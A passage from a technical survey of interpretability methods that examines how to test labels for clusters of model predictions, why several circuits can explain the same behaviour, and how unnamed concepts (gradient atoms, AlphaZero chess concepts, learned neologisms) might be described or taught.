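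McCann proposes scoring a label on pairs of texts, where one text activates the feature but not a similar feature, and the other does the reverse. A label that describes both features equally well would score about 0.5. The paper doesn't apply this score to any labels, but two other projects have used comparably difficult texts. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses separate sets of articles for writing and testing descriptions, and includes texts where a similar feature is active but the one in question is not. Two language models each wrote descriptions and tested the other's. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) describes a test with 20 texts that activate the feature, 10 that don't activate it at all, and 10 near misses. Its baseline is the score that another feature's description gets on the same texts.

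### Should anyone trust a readable label?

The case against readable labels starts with how the reader's examples are selected. The researchers choose the pool, the algorithm picks out similar members, and the display may show only those nearest the cluster's centre or shorten their text. A label can therefore describe the examples accurately but may not hold for other texts. Reading a random sample of the members avoids seeing only the most central ones, but the sample still depends on the researchers' pool and the algorithm's grouping.

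People also find patterns in small samples. In the BERT experiment, at least one annotator found a pattern in 52 per cent of the random sets. These patterns may have been real, because ten texts have so many properties that some will be shared by chance. Suppose a reader would notice any of 200 independent properties, each present in a tenth of all texts. The chance that at least five of ten random texts share a particular property is 0.16 per cent, but the chance that at least five share one or more of the 200 is about 28 per cent. With 20 texts, the chance that at least half share one or more of the 200 falls to about 0.1 per cent. Chance patterns are therefore a serious problem for clusters with few members, but much less of one for clusters with hundreds, if the analyst reads enough of them.

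A wrong label can do harm because it often replaces the examples. Patel and colleagues' system groups features by their descriptions, so an error in a description can put a feature in the wrong group. Readers can also take a label to mean something other than what was intended. More than 30 per cent of the GPT-4 explanations that Huang and colleagues audited contain the phrase "related to", and someone who reads "pizza and related food items" can't tell whether the label covers pasta.

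These points justify distrust of an untested label, but they don't show that most labels are false. The usual reply is that a label is a hypothesis, and reading examples is a reasonable way to come up with one. The slice experiment supports this, since people who looked at Domino's slices were correct about twice as often as those who looked at random errors. *Position* (2026), a paper about studying how models change during training, argues that interpretability claims should predict when a model will generalise, when it will fail, and which interventions would change its behaviour. The reply is convincing where researchers test such predictions, but it doesn't support the thousands of labels that go into a database untested.

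### Testing a label on an invented cluster

Suppose an analyst has clustered 30,000 of a model's predictions on web pages by attribution score, and one cluster has 120 members. In one member, the text is "The first wall is 3 metres high and the second is 4" and the model predicts "metres". In others, it predicts "degrees", "kilograms" or "miles".

Before reading any members, the analyst splits them at random into three groups of 40, keeping predictions from the same document together. After reading the first group, the analyst writes the label "a unit of measurement after a number" and settles doubtful cases, such as whether "dollars" counts as a unit.

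In the second group, 38 of the 40 members fit the label, so recall is 95 per cent. To estimate precision, the analyst reads a random 3,000 of the 29,880 predictions outside the cluster and finds that 27 fit. At that rate, about 269 of the 29,880 would fit. If 95 per cent of the cluster fits, 114 members do, so precision is 114 / (114 + 269), or about 30 per cent.

Many of the 27 outside texts are like "Water boils at 100", where the model must supply "degrees" although no unit has appeared yet. But texts in the cluster have nearly always used the same unit earlier. The analyst therefore changes the label to "a unit that the text has already used with another number" and tests it on the third group, which was not used to write either label. This time 34 of the 40 fit. Too few outside texts fit the new label for a random sample to give a good estimate, so the analyst searches the whole pool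 for repeated units and finds 34.

The analyst also has a language model judge whether each text in the third group, and each of 40 texts from outside the cluster, fits each label. The outside texts are random in one version of the test and near misses in the other. The near misses include measurements with no earlier unit and members of neighbouring clusters.

| Measure | First label (%) | Revised label (%) |
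| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 95 | 85 |
| Precision | 30 | 75 |
| Members that fit, as a share of all texts that fit or belong | 29 | 66 |
| Judge's accuracy with random texts | 97 | 92 |
| Judge's accuracy with near misses | 65 | 88 |

The first label scores higher in the test with random texts but lower in the test with near misses. As a control, the analyst gives the judge labels from unrelated clusters, which should score about 50 per cent. If they score much higher, the judge is probably using some other difference between the texts, such as their length.

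The revised label also suggests how the model makes its prediction, and that explanation needs a separate test. The analyst changes "3 metres" to "3 feet" in the text about walls. If the model copies the earlier unit, it should now predict "feet". If it still predicts "metres", it may be relying on the subject of the text. Changing an earlier word that isn't a unit shows how much an unrelated edit affects the prediction.

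Finally, the analyst mean-ablates the parts of the model with the highest attribution scores in the cluster. If these parts are specific to repeated units, the predictions in the third group should get much worse and the prediction after "Water boils at 100" should hardly change. If both get worse by the same amount, the parts probably handle units in general. "A unit of measurement after a number" would then be a poor label for the cluster but a better one for the parts.

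## Different circuits for the same examples

Several labels often fit the texts in a cluster, and the usual way to choose between them is to interpret the cluster's circuit. But a search normally returns only one circuit. If another set of parts would reproduce the same predictions and suggest a different label, the label depends on which circuit the search happened to find.

### Every explanation of a very small network

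Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough for every circuit to be listed. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and otherwise 0. They tested each circuit in this network by deleting everything outside it, and found 85 that made no errors.

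They interpreted each circuit by assigning every neuron a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that was consistent with its activations. Each circuit allowed 536 interpretations on average.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for exclusive or and searching for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. To test a match, they copied neuron activations from a run on another input, changed the algorithm's step in the same way, and checked whether the network and the algorithm gave the same output. Both algorithms matched perfectly, and there were 159 ways of assigning their steps to neurons. In another network, four of the 56 formulas they tried matched perfectly.

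No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and the number rose quickly with network size. The median was 38 for networks with two neurons per hidden layer and 910,000 for those with five.

These counts overstate how much the explanations differ. The paper lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit. In some, a neuron computes "P or Q", and in others just "P", where P means that the inputs are not both 1 and Q means that neither is 1. The two gates differ only when Q is true and P is false, which can't happen. If we count interpretations that differ only in impossible cases as one, six of the 24 remain. Some of the remaining variety comes from treating neurons as either true or false when they have roughly three levels of activation, for none, one or both of the inputs being 1. Describing such a neuron as counting the ones would avoid having to choose between true-or-false readings.

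Extrapolating from these networks to language models is also hard. Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, and a language model learns far more than four tasks. But in a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

### Two circuits for one task in GPT-2

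Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in a real language model. On the indirect-object task, they trained a search procedure to choose which of GPT-2's roughly 32,500 connections to keep and set the rest to zero, while preserving the model's preference for the right name. They then searched again, with a penalty for each connection reused from the first circuit.

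The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both gave the right name every time. They shared 96 connections, a Jaccard similarity of 4.1 per cent. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, although two random circuits of these sizes would share only about 46. On eight other benchmarks, pairs of circuits with accuracies above 91 per cent had similarities between 5 and 11 per cent.

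With the first circuit removed, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, about what guessing would give, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's connections were still in place. The results therefore don't show that GPT-2 has two separate routes to the right name, since removing one should leave the other working. Either the 96 shared connections matter a great deal, or the rest of the model interferes with the second circuit unless the rest is set to zero.

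There is good evidence that the shared connections matter. Across 20 circuits for this task, 11 connections appeared in every one. Circuits that each keep about 3 per cent of the connections would almost certainly share none by chance, although Chen and colleagues emphasise how small the number is. Those 11 connections alone gave an accuracy above 90 per cent, and three of them gave 86.7 per cent. When the researchers excluded those three from the search, they could no longer find a circuit with an accuracy above 80 per cent.

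The search succeeded again once they separated the two name orders. For each order, it found small circuits that worked well without the three connections. Whether a connection seems indispensable can therefore depend on which examples an analyst groups together. Rai and colleagues showed that a circuit found on a mixture of two tasks can be faithful to both, and here mixing the name orders made the three connections look more essential than they were for either order.

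The circuits could also differ partly because the test was undemanding. They only had to rank the right name above one wrong name. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues compared this kind of target with one that required circuits to reproduce all of the model's next-token probabilities. Under the stricter target, the lowest similarity between two circuits for the indirect-object task rose from 0.064 to 0.340, so circuits could still differ, but much less.

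### Many small contributions

The paper also explains why alternative circuits should exist. Suppose a model gives the right answer whenever the contributions of its active parts total at least 5. Two parts that contribute 4 and 2 are enough, and so are two other parts that contribute 3 each, since each pair totals 6. These two circuits share no parts, and neither is necessary, because the other is still enough when it is removed.

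With more parts, such coincidences become unavoidable. There are about 138 billion ways to choose a circuit of 20 parts from 40. If each part contributes between 0 and 10, the total lies between 0 and 200, so rounding to whole numbers leaves only 201 possible totals. On average, nearly 700 million circuits share each total. Chen and colleagues' proof uses this kind of counting, along with the fact that two circuits give the same answer if the difference between their totals is small enough relative to the model's margin.

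The argument becomes weaker as the number of examples grows, because two circuits then have to match on every example. With 40 parts, five examples allow about 328 billion combinations of totals. That is more than the number of circuits, so no two circuits have to match on all five. They still might, and the GPT-2 experiment shows that circuits can agree on a whole test set without matching exactly. But a large, varied cluster should rule out more circuits than a small, uniform one.

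The proof also assumes that contributions approximately add up, which need not hold in a nonlinear network, and that each circuit's output stays close to the full model's. An analyst would have to check both assumptions. Counting shows only that two circuits must resemble each other, and both circuits could be wrong.

### Different connections, same computation

Two circuits can contain different connections and still do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this on their copying task. Each text has five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and the first five words again, after which the model should predict the target. The researchers kept this rule fixed and used five sets of words, four grouped by how common the words were in the training data and one control set with a natural mixture. They ran three searches for each set in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75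 circuits.

In the largest model, circuits for different bands had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.366. Circuits from repeated searches within one band reached only 0.385, so nearly all the difference came from the search. The low similarity between bands is therefore weak evidence that rare words have their own mechanism.

To test the remaining difference, the researchers started with the connections found for all five bands of words and added those found for only one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy, measured from 0 to 1, by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others. Connections that had seemed specific to one band were therefore almost as useful for the others. In the smallest model, which is bad at the task, the gain on the other bands was 81 per cent of the gain on the band itself.

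Reassuringly, heads known to copy repeated sequences were concentrated in the shared connections. But about nine in ten of the connections specific to one band appeared in only one of the three searches, so an analyst who based a label on them would mostly have been describing noise.

To check that the test does not always find transfer, the researchers also trained small models to follow two rules. Depending on a cue, the model had to copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six models, ablation had already confirmed that the rules depended on different parts. Circuits for the two rules had a similarity of 0.211, and parts specific to one rule did not help with the other. The same method can therefore detect a real difference, at least when it is this large.

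This is a good reply to anyone who infers different mechanisms from different connections, but only a partial reply to the problem of non-uniqueness. Most of the tests compare outputs, and circuits that reached the answer by different steps could also work on each other's texts. Bayat Makou and colleagues did compare internal activity, by copying it from one text into another, either within a band or between bands. The model then gave the first text's answer, and did so equally well in both cases. But they report this for the layer where copying worked best, which was layer 23 of 24 in one model and 21 of 24 in another. The activity may already contain the answer by then, so the test reveals little about how the model found it.

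Transfer was also uneven. In the largest model, circuits for the two rarer bands were 92.1 per cent accurate on the two more common ones, while circuits for the more common bands were 71.7 per cent accurate on the rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the larger size of the circuits for rare words. The pattern didn't hold for subject-verb agreement. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell from their evidence whether the model has several independent routes or the search just picks different parts of one.

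The way researchers test a circuit can completely hide these differences. Many keep every outgoing connection from each part in the circuit, including connections the search rejected. In the largest model, this raised the accuracy of the shared connections by 0.85. An analyst could then interpret a small circuit whose apparent success depended largely on connections outside it.

### Circuits that would appear for any cluster

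A circuit can recur across a cluster's examples without being evidence of what that cluster represents. Li and Subramani call a circuit consistent if it recurs across a task's examples, and specific if ablating it harms its own task more than ablating other tasks' circuits does. Their circuits of attention heads and whole blocks of neurons were consistent but hardly specific. Their circuits of individual neurons were inconsistent but more specific, since ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more than ablating another task's did.

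In Gemma-2-2B, feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. Besides the differing content of the texts, the low consistency may reflect redundancy like that in Chen and colleagues' circuits. If several neurons can serve the same function, small differences between texts may determine which of them score highest, though Li and Subramani didn't test this.

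In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 heads and blocks appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were blocks of neurons and three were heads, one of which attended mainly to the marker at the start of the text. An analyst who found these parts in a cluster's circuit and tried to account for them in the label would probably be describing processing that the model uses for everything.

Heads and blocks that recur across examples aren't necessarily important. For questions in Boolean logic, the same ones recurred across examples, but ablating them did little more damage than ablating a random set of the same size and type. For addition, however, the heads and blocks that belonged to its circuit but not to another task's accounted for 95 per cent of accuracy on addition, compared with 25 per cent on the other tasks. So even a coarse circuit can contain parts specific to its task, but finding them requires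 comparing it with other circuits.

The conclusions about consistency and specificity held when the researchers replaced activations with their averages instead of zero. A different attribution method raised the specificity gap for heads and blocks from 0.7 to 5.4 points.

### All 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons

Researchers often support a proposed circuit by ablating a group of neurons and showing that the model's answer changes. For example, Goodfire removed 18 neurons from a large model, which then answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how much of such a group is necessary. The experiments used smaller models and groups of only 12 neurons, which made it possible to test all 4,096 subsets of each group.

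In one experiment, Qwen3-0.6B chose between two cities in questions about capitals. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's margin, the right answer's logit minus the wrong one's, by 27 per cent. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons had a similar effect on new questions, so the group passed the usual checks.

However, replacing the same neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The activations typically differed by only 0.12 from their average on other questions, while their typical size was 2.53. Setting them to zero removed a nearly constant signal that the model relied on, and the neurons showed no sign of carrying information about any particular capital. A label such as "knows that Paris is the capital of France" would have been wrong despite the successful ablation.

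The other main experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. For each question, Yavuz copied the activations of 12 selected neurons from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This made the intermediate name the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases across three models. Copying random neurons never had this effect.

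The whole group was rarely necessary. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This was more common when the model's confidence was low, occurring in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4 but only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose this cut-off after looking at some of the data and calls the finding exploratory.

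We'd expect this pattern if the neurons' effects roughly add up. Suppose four neurons can reduce the margin by 4, 2, 3 and 3. If the margin is 4.5, any two of them are enough, so two separate pairs can each change the answer. If the margin is 7.5, changing the answer takes three neurons, and any two groups of three must overlap. The neurons are identical in both cases, so whether a circuit looks unique depends partly on how close the model was to a different answer. Gradient clusters like Michaud and colleagues' contain only predictions made with near certainty, so their circuits may look unique more often than circuits for ordinary text.

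This experiment doesn't show that the neurons represent Simba in particular. Copying their activations from an unrelated two-step question reduced the margin by 85 to 92 per cent in the median case, so much of the effect came from disrupting the original answer. However, the neurons' effect was specific to their question, because the same 12 neurons had little effect when Yavuz used them on other questions.

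### What a circuit can support

Finding a circuit for a cluster shows only that its parts are enough to reproduce the predictions on that cluster when the other parts are replaced in a particular way. Calling it *the* circuit for the cluster implies that it is the only one, which few studies have tested. The table lists some stronger claims and the checks they need.

| Claim about the cluster | Check | Result that would count against it |
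| --- | --- | --- |
| The circuit works for this kind of example | Test it on held-out members, keeping only its own connections | Accuracy falls on new members |
| The parts carry information about the particular text | Replace their activations with averages and with values from other members | Only setting them to zero has an effect |
| The parts are specific to the cluster | Ablate them on other clusters, and ablate other clusters' circuits on this one | The damage is similar everywhere |
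| The model handles two clusters differently | Test each cluster's circuit on the other cluster | Both circuits work on both clusters |
| The model has no other way to do it | Search again with a penalty for reusing parts | A different circuit works equally well |

Failing to find an alternative can't fully establish the last claim, because another method might find one. Ablating parts one at a time doesn't establish it either, as the redundant neurons in the "an" group showed.

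A label may not need a unique circuit, though. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation can be useful for prediction or control even if others fit equally well. Such an explanation is enough for someone who only wants to stop a classifier from using gender, but not for someone who wants to know whether a model finds the subject of a sentence or copies the number of the nearest noun, because alternative circuits might support different answers.

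In that situation, the analyst can interpret several circuits and keep what they have in common. For the cluster in which the model predicts "to", Marks and colleagues described one branch for words that directly precede an infinitive and another for cases with a noun in between. If a second circuit, found with a penalty for reusing the first one's features, contained the same division, that would be much better evidence for the division than a more detailed reading of the first circuit. If the second circuit predicted "to" equally well without separate branches, the label "predicts 'to' after certain verbs" would still be sound, but the claim about two branches would apply only to the first circuit.

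## Clusters that have no ready description

Marks and colleagues described two of their clusters, 382 and 475, and left thousands of others unlabelled. Most studies describe the clusters that are easy to interpret and say little about the rest. But *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) reports how many groups of training documents an algorithm found, 500, and describes 50 of them.

### Five hundred atoms

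Rosser studied what the model Gemma-3 4B learns from fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. The dataset had 5,000 documents, each pairing an instruction with a response, and covered tasks such as arithmetic, grammar correction and writing code. Fine-tuning changed 2.2 million added parameters and left the rest of the model fixed.

For each document, the method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the added parameters, much as Michaud and colleagues did for single tokens. The loss is far more sensitive to some directions of change than to others, and these would dominate any comparison. The method therefore keeps 6,800 directions and rescales them so that a step of a given size changes the loss by roughly the same amount in each. It then approximates every document's rescaled gradient, ĝ(i), as a weighted sum:

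ĝ(i) ≈ α(i,1) × d(1) + … + α(i,500) × d(500)

Each d is an atom, a direction in which training on some of the documents would push the parameters. Most of the weights α are zero, and an atom's cluster is the documents where its weight is not zero. One document can therefore belong to several clusters, so this method suits text that draws on several skills better than k-means does.

The algorithm returns 500 atoms whatever the data, so Rosser needed a way to judge them. The coherence score takes the 20 documents on which an atom is most active and averages the cosine similarity of their gradients over all pairs:

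coherence = average of cos(g(a), g(b)) over all pairs a, b

Five atoms scored above 0.5 out of a maximum of 1: short factual questions, grammar editing, yes/no classification, simple arithmetic, and sorting into several categories. Another 38 scored between 0.1 and 0.5, and the other 457 scored below 0.1.

Rosser wrote the descriptions by reading the same 20 documents for each of the top 50 atoms. An atom's coherence score only loosely matches how easy the atom is to interpret. The atom ranked ninth, with a score of 0.298, mixes code, translation and operations on sets, while another, with a score of 0.103, is plainly about bulleted lists.

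Rosser says that most of the atoms are noise or overly broad mixtures, but gives no examples from below the top 50. A low score is weak evidence that an atom is either of these. At the setting Rosser used, a typical atom covered about 100 documents, so each document used roughly ten atoms. Suppose each document's gradient consisted of ten equal, perpendicular parts. Two documents that shared exactly one part would have a cosine similarity of 0.1, so an atom could capture a real shared component and still score 0.1.

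The score also uses the original gradients, without the rescaling that stops a few sensitive directions from dominating, so documents that share a component in a less sensitive direction could look unrelated. Scoring random sets of 20 documents would show how low a score has to be before it suggests noise, but the paper doesn't report such a baseline.

### Steering with labelled atoms

Rosser tested five atoms by adding each one to the model's parameters or subtracting it, at five strengths. Each atom had 100 questions, about 60 of which invited the behaviour, and a simple text pattern detected whether the behaviour occurred. The table shows the highest and lowest rates across all settings.

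| Atom | Coherence | Normal rate (%) | Highest (%) | Lowest (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes/no answers | 0.647 | 39 | 51 | 0 |
| Code | 0.201 | 42 | 58 | 28 |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50 | 55 | 0 |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33 | 94 | 0 |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58 | 59 | 8 |

The rise in bulleted lists is convincing. The falls are harder to interpret, because a large enough change to the parameters damages the model overall, and a damaged model also stops writing lists. At high strengths, steering with the yes/no atom made the output incoherent. The paper doesn't report a comparison with random directions of the same length, which would have been useful.

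All five atoms had descriptions, so the experiment did not test whether an atom without one can steer the model. The bulleted-list atom had one of the lowest coherence scores of the five but the largest effect, so the unlabelled atoms are worth trying too. Rosser's test needs a label, because someone has to decide which text pattern to count. A researcher could avoid this by using KL divergence to check whether applying an unlabelled atom changes the model's predictions more on the atom's own documents than on others, and more than a random direction would change them.

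### Five reasons for the lack of a label

The members may have nothing in common, and the cluster may be an artefact of the algorithm. If so, it should not reappear when the researcher repeats the clustering with a different random start or on another half of the data. Its circuit should also do no better on new members than the circuits of random groups of examples, which is the control that Rai and colleagues used.

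A cluster that reappears could still be an artefact, because an algorithm can make the same mistake every time. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun and Stolfo (2025) examined this possibility for sparse autoencoder features that are active on a large share of all texts. Such features are hard to describe, and researchers had suspected that the training procedure created them. Sun and Stolfo removed the directions these features covered from the model's activity and trained new autoencoders on what was left. Few new features of this kind appeared, although the training procedure could still have created them. The features therefore seem to reflect something in the model, and many have a function, such as tracking position in the text or regulating how spread out the model's predictions are. One could test a cluster similarly by removing the component its members share and clustering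 again.

A cluster can also be hard to label because it mixes mechanisms. Each member may fit one of two good descriptions, while any phrase that covers both is so broad that it would fit half the data. In that case, asking the algorithm for more clusters should split the cluster into parts that are easy to describe, and the circuit for each part should work badly on the other. If the cluster is an artefact, its parts should be no easier to describe than the whole. Rosser's atom for code, translation and set operations is a natural candidate for this test.

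Sometimes the examples don't show what a cluster represents, as with the suppressed word "fraction", and the analyst has to compare predictions before and after ablation. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) describes an extreme case, "dead" features that no known text activated. Describing these features by the words they promote helped find texts that did activate them. The changes an atom makes to the model's output might suggest a description even when its 20 documents don't.

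The cluster may also be too small or too large. One of Rosser's atoms was active on only nine documents, too few to tell a shared property from coincidence. Grammar correction appeared in three of the top 50 atoms and code generation in five. Someone who read just one of the grammar clusters could easily recognise grammar correction, but not explain why the algorithm had separated it from the other two. Cluster size depends heavily on the sparsity penalty, which controls how many weights are zero. With a penalty ten times weaker, a typical atom covered about 2,500 of the 5,000 documents, and only about 20 atoms scored above 0.1. If a cluster becomes readable after merging it with its neighbours or adding new members, granularity was the problem.

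A cluster may also be real and uniform but capture something people have no word for. The lack of a label isn't enough to show this, because a label would also be missing under every other explanation. Better evidence would be that people can recognise new members without being able to say how.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, devised a test that could provide such evidence. A person sees five short texts, four of which activate a feature, and has to pick out the one that does not, without any description of the feature. Across 56 features from a small language model, people chose correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. They scored above 80 per cent on a third of the features and below 30 per cent on one in seven.

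Paulo and Belrose argue that a feature can be interpretable even if nobody can express its meaning briefly. Their results are compatible with this but don't show that such features exist, because they took the test themselves and may have silently thought of a phrase for each set. Asking test-takers to write down their phrase afterwards, and checking it on other texts, would separate the features people can describe from those they can only recognise.

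### Teaching a chess concept without naming it

Chess is a good place to look for concepts without names, because computers play it better than people and a player's progress is easy to measure. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; preprint 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from the program and taught them to four grandmasters through examples.

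AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The search produces a line of play that the program prefers and others that it rejects. From each such comparison, Schut and colleagues looked for a vector v that satisfies

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

Here z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the activity of one of the network's layers after t steps of the preferred line and a rejected line, respectively. The vector stands for something the preferred line has at least as much of as the rejected line at every step. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality. To make an accidental solution less likely, they favoured vectors with few non-zero entries and used several rejected lines that branched off at different points. Other positions that satisfied the same inequalities became the concept's examples. These positions are a cluster in the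 sense used here, since a computation grouped them and nobody labelled them.

The researchers began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. This favoured ideas that the program had learned late in training. They then applied two filters:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move on a concept's examples, trained it on some of these examples and tested it on the others. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
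- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each vector from the main directions of the network's activity on AlphaZero's games, and again from those on grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed 27.1 per cent of what remained.

Of 1,000 candidates, only about 17 would survive both stages. The teachability filter is the better evidence that a concept's examples belong together, since training on some of them helped with others. But training on a concept's examples also helped the earlier version on random positions, more than training on random positions did, so some of these examples may just be useful for learning chess in general. The novelty filter depends on what people have played, so an idea that grandmasters understand but rarely get to use could pass it.

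All four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles from the same concepts. The researchers never gave them a label for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
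| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. If the 13 concepts are the sample, eight rises, two falls and a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is still probably real, but much less certain than the paper's figure suggests.

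The bigger problem is the lack of a control group. Seeing AlphaZero's answers may have taught the players to look for strange, slow moves in general. Schut and colleagues, who call the study a proof of concept, acknowledge this possibility but think players of this strength are less open to such priming because they search for unusual ideas anyway. When they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared the concept's examples with random positions. They could have made a similar comparison with the grandmasters by having some of them study AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions before taking the same final test.

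Schut and colleagues' attempt to describe one concept shows how hard labelling can be. In one of its puzzles, a bishop move provokes a small weakness that later makes a queen sacrifice work. In another, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice beside White's own king. They describe the concept roughly as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes. This description surely fits a great many positions outside the concept, so its precision must be very low. They concede that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept nevertheless improved from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

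A cluster may have a good description that hasn't been found yet. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) scored explanations of chess moves by how well their ideas carried over to new positions. Language models did badly when asked directly, because they tended to mention superficial facts about the board. A method that looks for properties present in one continuation and absent from the other nearly tripled the average score. For at least some moves, the models already had the necessary vocabulary but lacked a good way to search for the right description.

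Some evidence also suggests that chess networks move away from human concepts as they process a position. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found that concepts such as control of the centre were up to 85 per cent readable in the early layers of a network that plays at grandmaster level, but 50 to 65 per cent readable in deeper layers. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or the network may have already used the familiar ones and stopped storing them.

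### Inventing a word

If people lack a word for what a cluster captures, they could invent one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, recommend this for machine concepts generally. One of their examples is a well-known "sentiment neuron", whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. They argue that this name encourages people to assume that the network's concept of sentiment matches their own, and that a new word would remind them that the two may differ.

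Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description in ordinary words may always be possible, but argue that using one would be as awkward as describing a house each time one wanted to mention it. A short word can also combine with others, as in "houseboat". This is a good argument for names, but they acknowledge that a name does not supply an explanation, and a cluster labelled "Cluster 217" already has a name.

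Their more interesting suggestion is to teach the model the word. They add a new token to the vocabulary and train only its vector, so the model behaves exactly as before when the token is absent. In one of their three experiments, on a machine concept, they had the model Gemma score its own answers and trained a word on the contrast between the best and worst. When asked for answers that were extremely good in this new sense, Gemma gave them an average score of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 when asked for answers that were extremely *not* good. A request for *not* good answers could produce a refusal, even for a tiramisu recipe, which was informative because Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores.

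Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, went on to ask the model what its new words meant. They trained words for seven kinds of answer, using prompts that ended in "Give me a … answer". To test a description, they put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured how much of the effect remained:

gap closed = (score with the description − normal score) / (training score − normal score)

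The long descriptions in the table are another model's summaries of the answers to twelve questions about the word.

| Kind of answer | New word (%) | Long description (%) | Most common synonym (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long | 36 | 39 | −1 |
| Short | 105 | 110 | 36 |
| One sentence | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 2 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 17 |
| Refusal | 95 | 76 | 23 |
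| Wrong | 103 | 127 | 13 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 25 |

The long descriptions usually worked, even though the model had never seen a definition of any of the words. But a description can pass this test and still mislead a reader. The description for wrong answers, for example, is an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters and to avoid complete sentences. It scores well because gibberish counts as a wrong answer. Hewitt and colleagues had trained the word on intentionally incorrect answers, so anyone who relied on the description would expect something quite different.

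Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for a word trained on one-sentence answers. Asking it for "a lack answer" then cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65 per cent of the way to one sentence. The same request also shortened replies from a different model, Gemini. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. If a model suggested "lack" as the label for a cluster, people would reject it as nonsense, even though it predicts the model's behaviour.

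Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) repeated the method on another model, Mistral 7B, in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*. A new word for short answers closed 95.5 per cent of the gap, and one for child-friendly answers closed 69.2 per cent. Plain instructions did about as well for short answers (94.8 per cent) and better for child-friendly ones (85.7 per cent). Using both words together reduced the child-friendly figure to 23.4 per cent, which counts against the claim that new words combine like ordinary ones, though Hewitt and colleagues had more success with combinations. When asked about the child-friendly word, the model sometimes invented other words, such as "Poornessily".

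When a model has to describe a learned vector in words, it often produces a generic phrase like "You are a helpful assistant", according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) cites findings that the ordinary words nearest to such a vector are often misleading and sometimes contradict the task. Even a good description may depend little on the vector. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), a prompt written from learned vectors scored 12.5 on an image task, while the same procedure without them scored 12.2. This last objection is weaker for flattery, since only the new word in the questions would suggest it.

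For clusters, the main limitation is that people chose nearly all these concepts beforehand and already had words for them. The closest exception is a new word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. Hewitt and colleagues could define this property by a calculation, but no simple phrase describes such answers. Using the new word produced them 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for a prompt with five examples. The next step would be to train a word on the documents of one of Rosser's unlabelled atoms and test whether the model's description of the word picks out documents that the atom affects.

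### Working with an unnamed cluster

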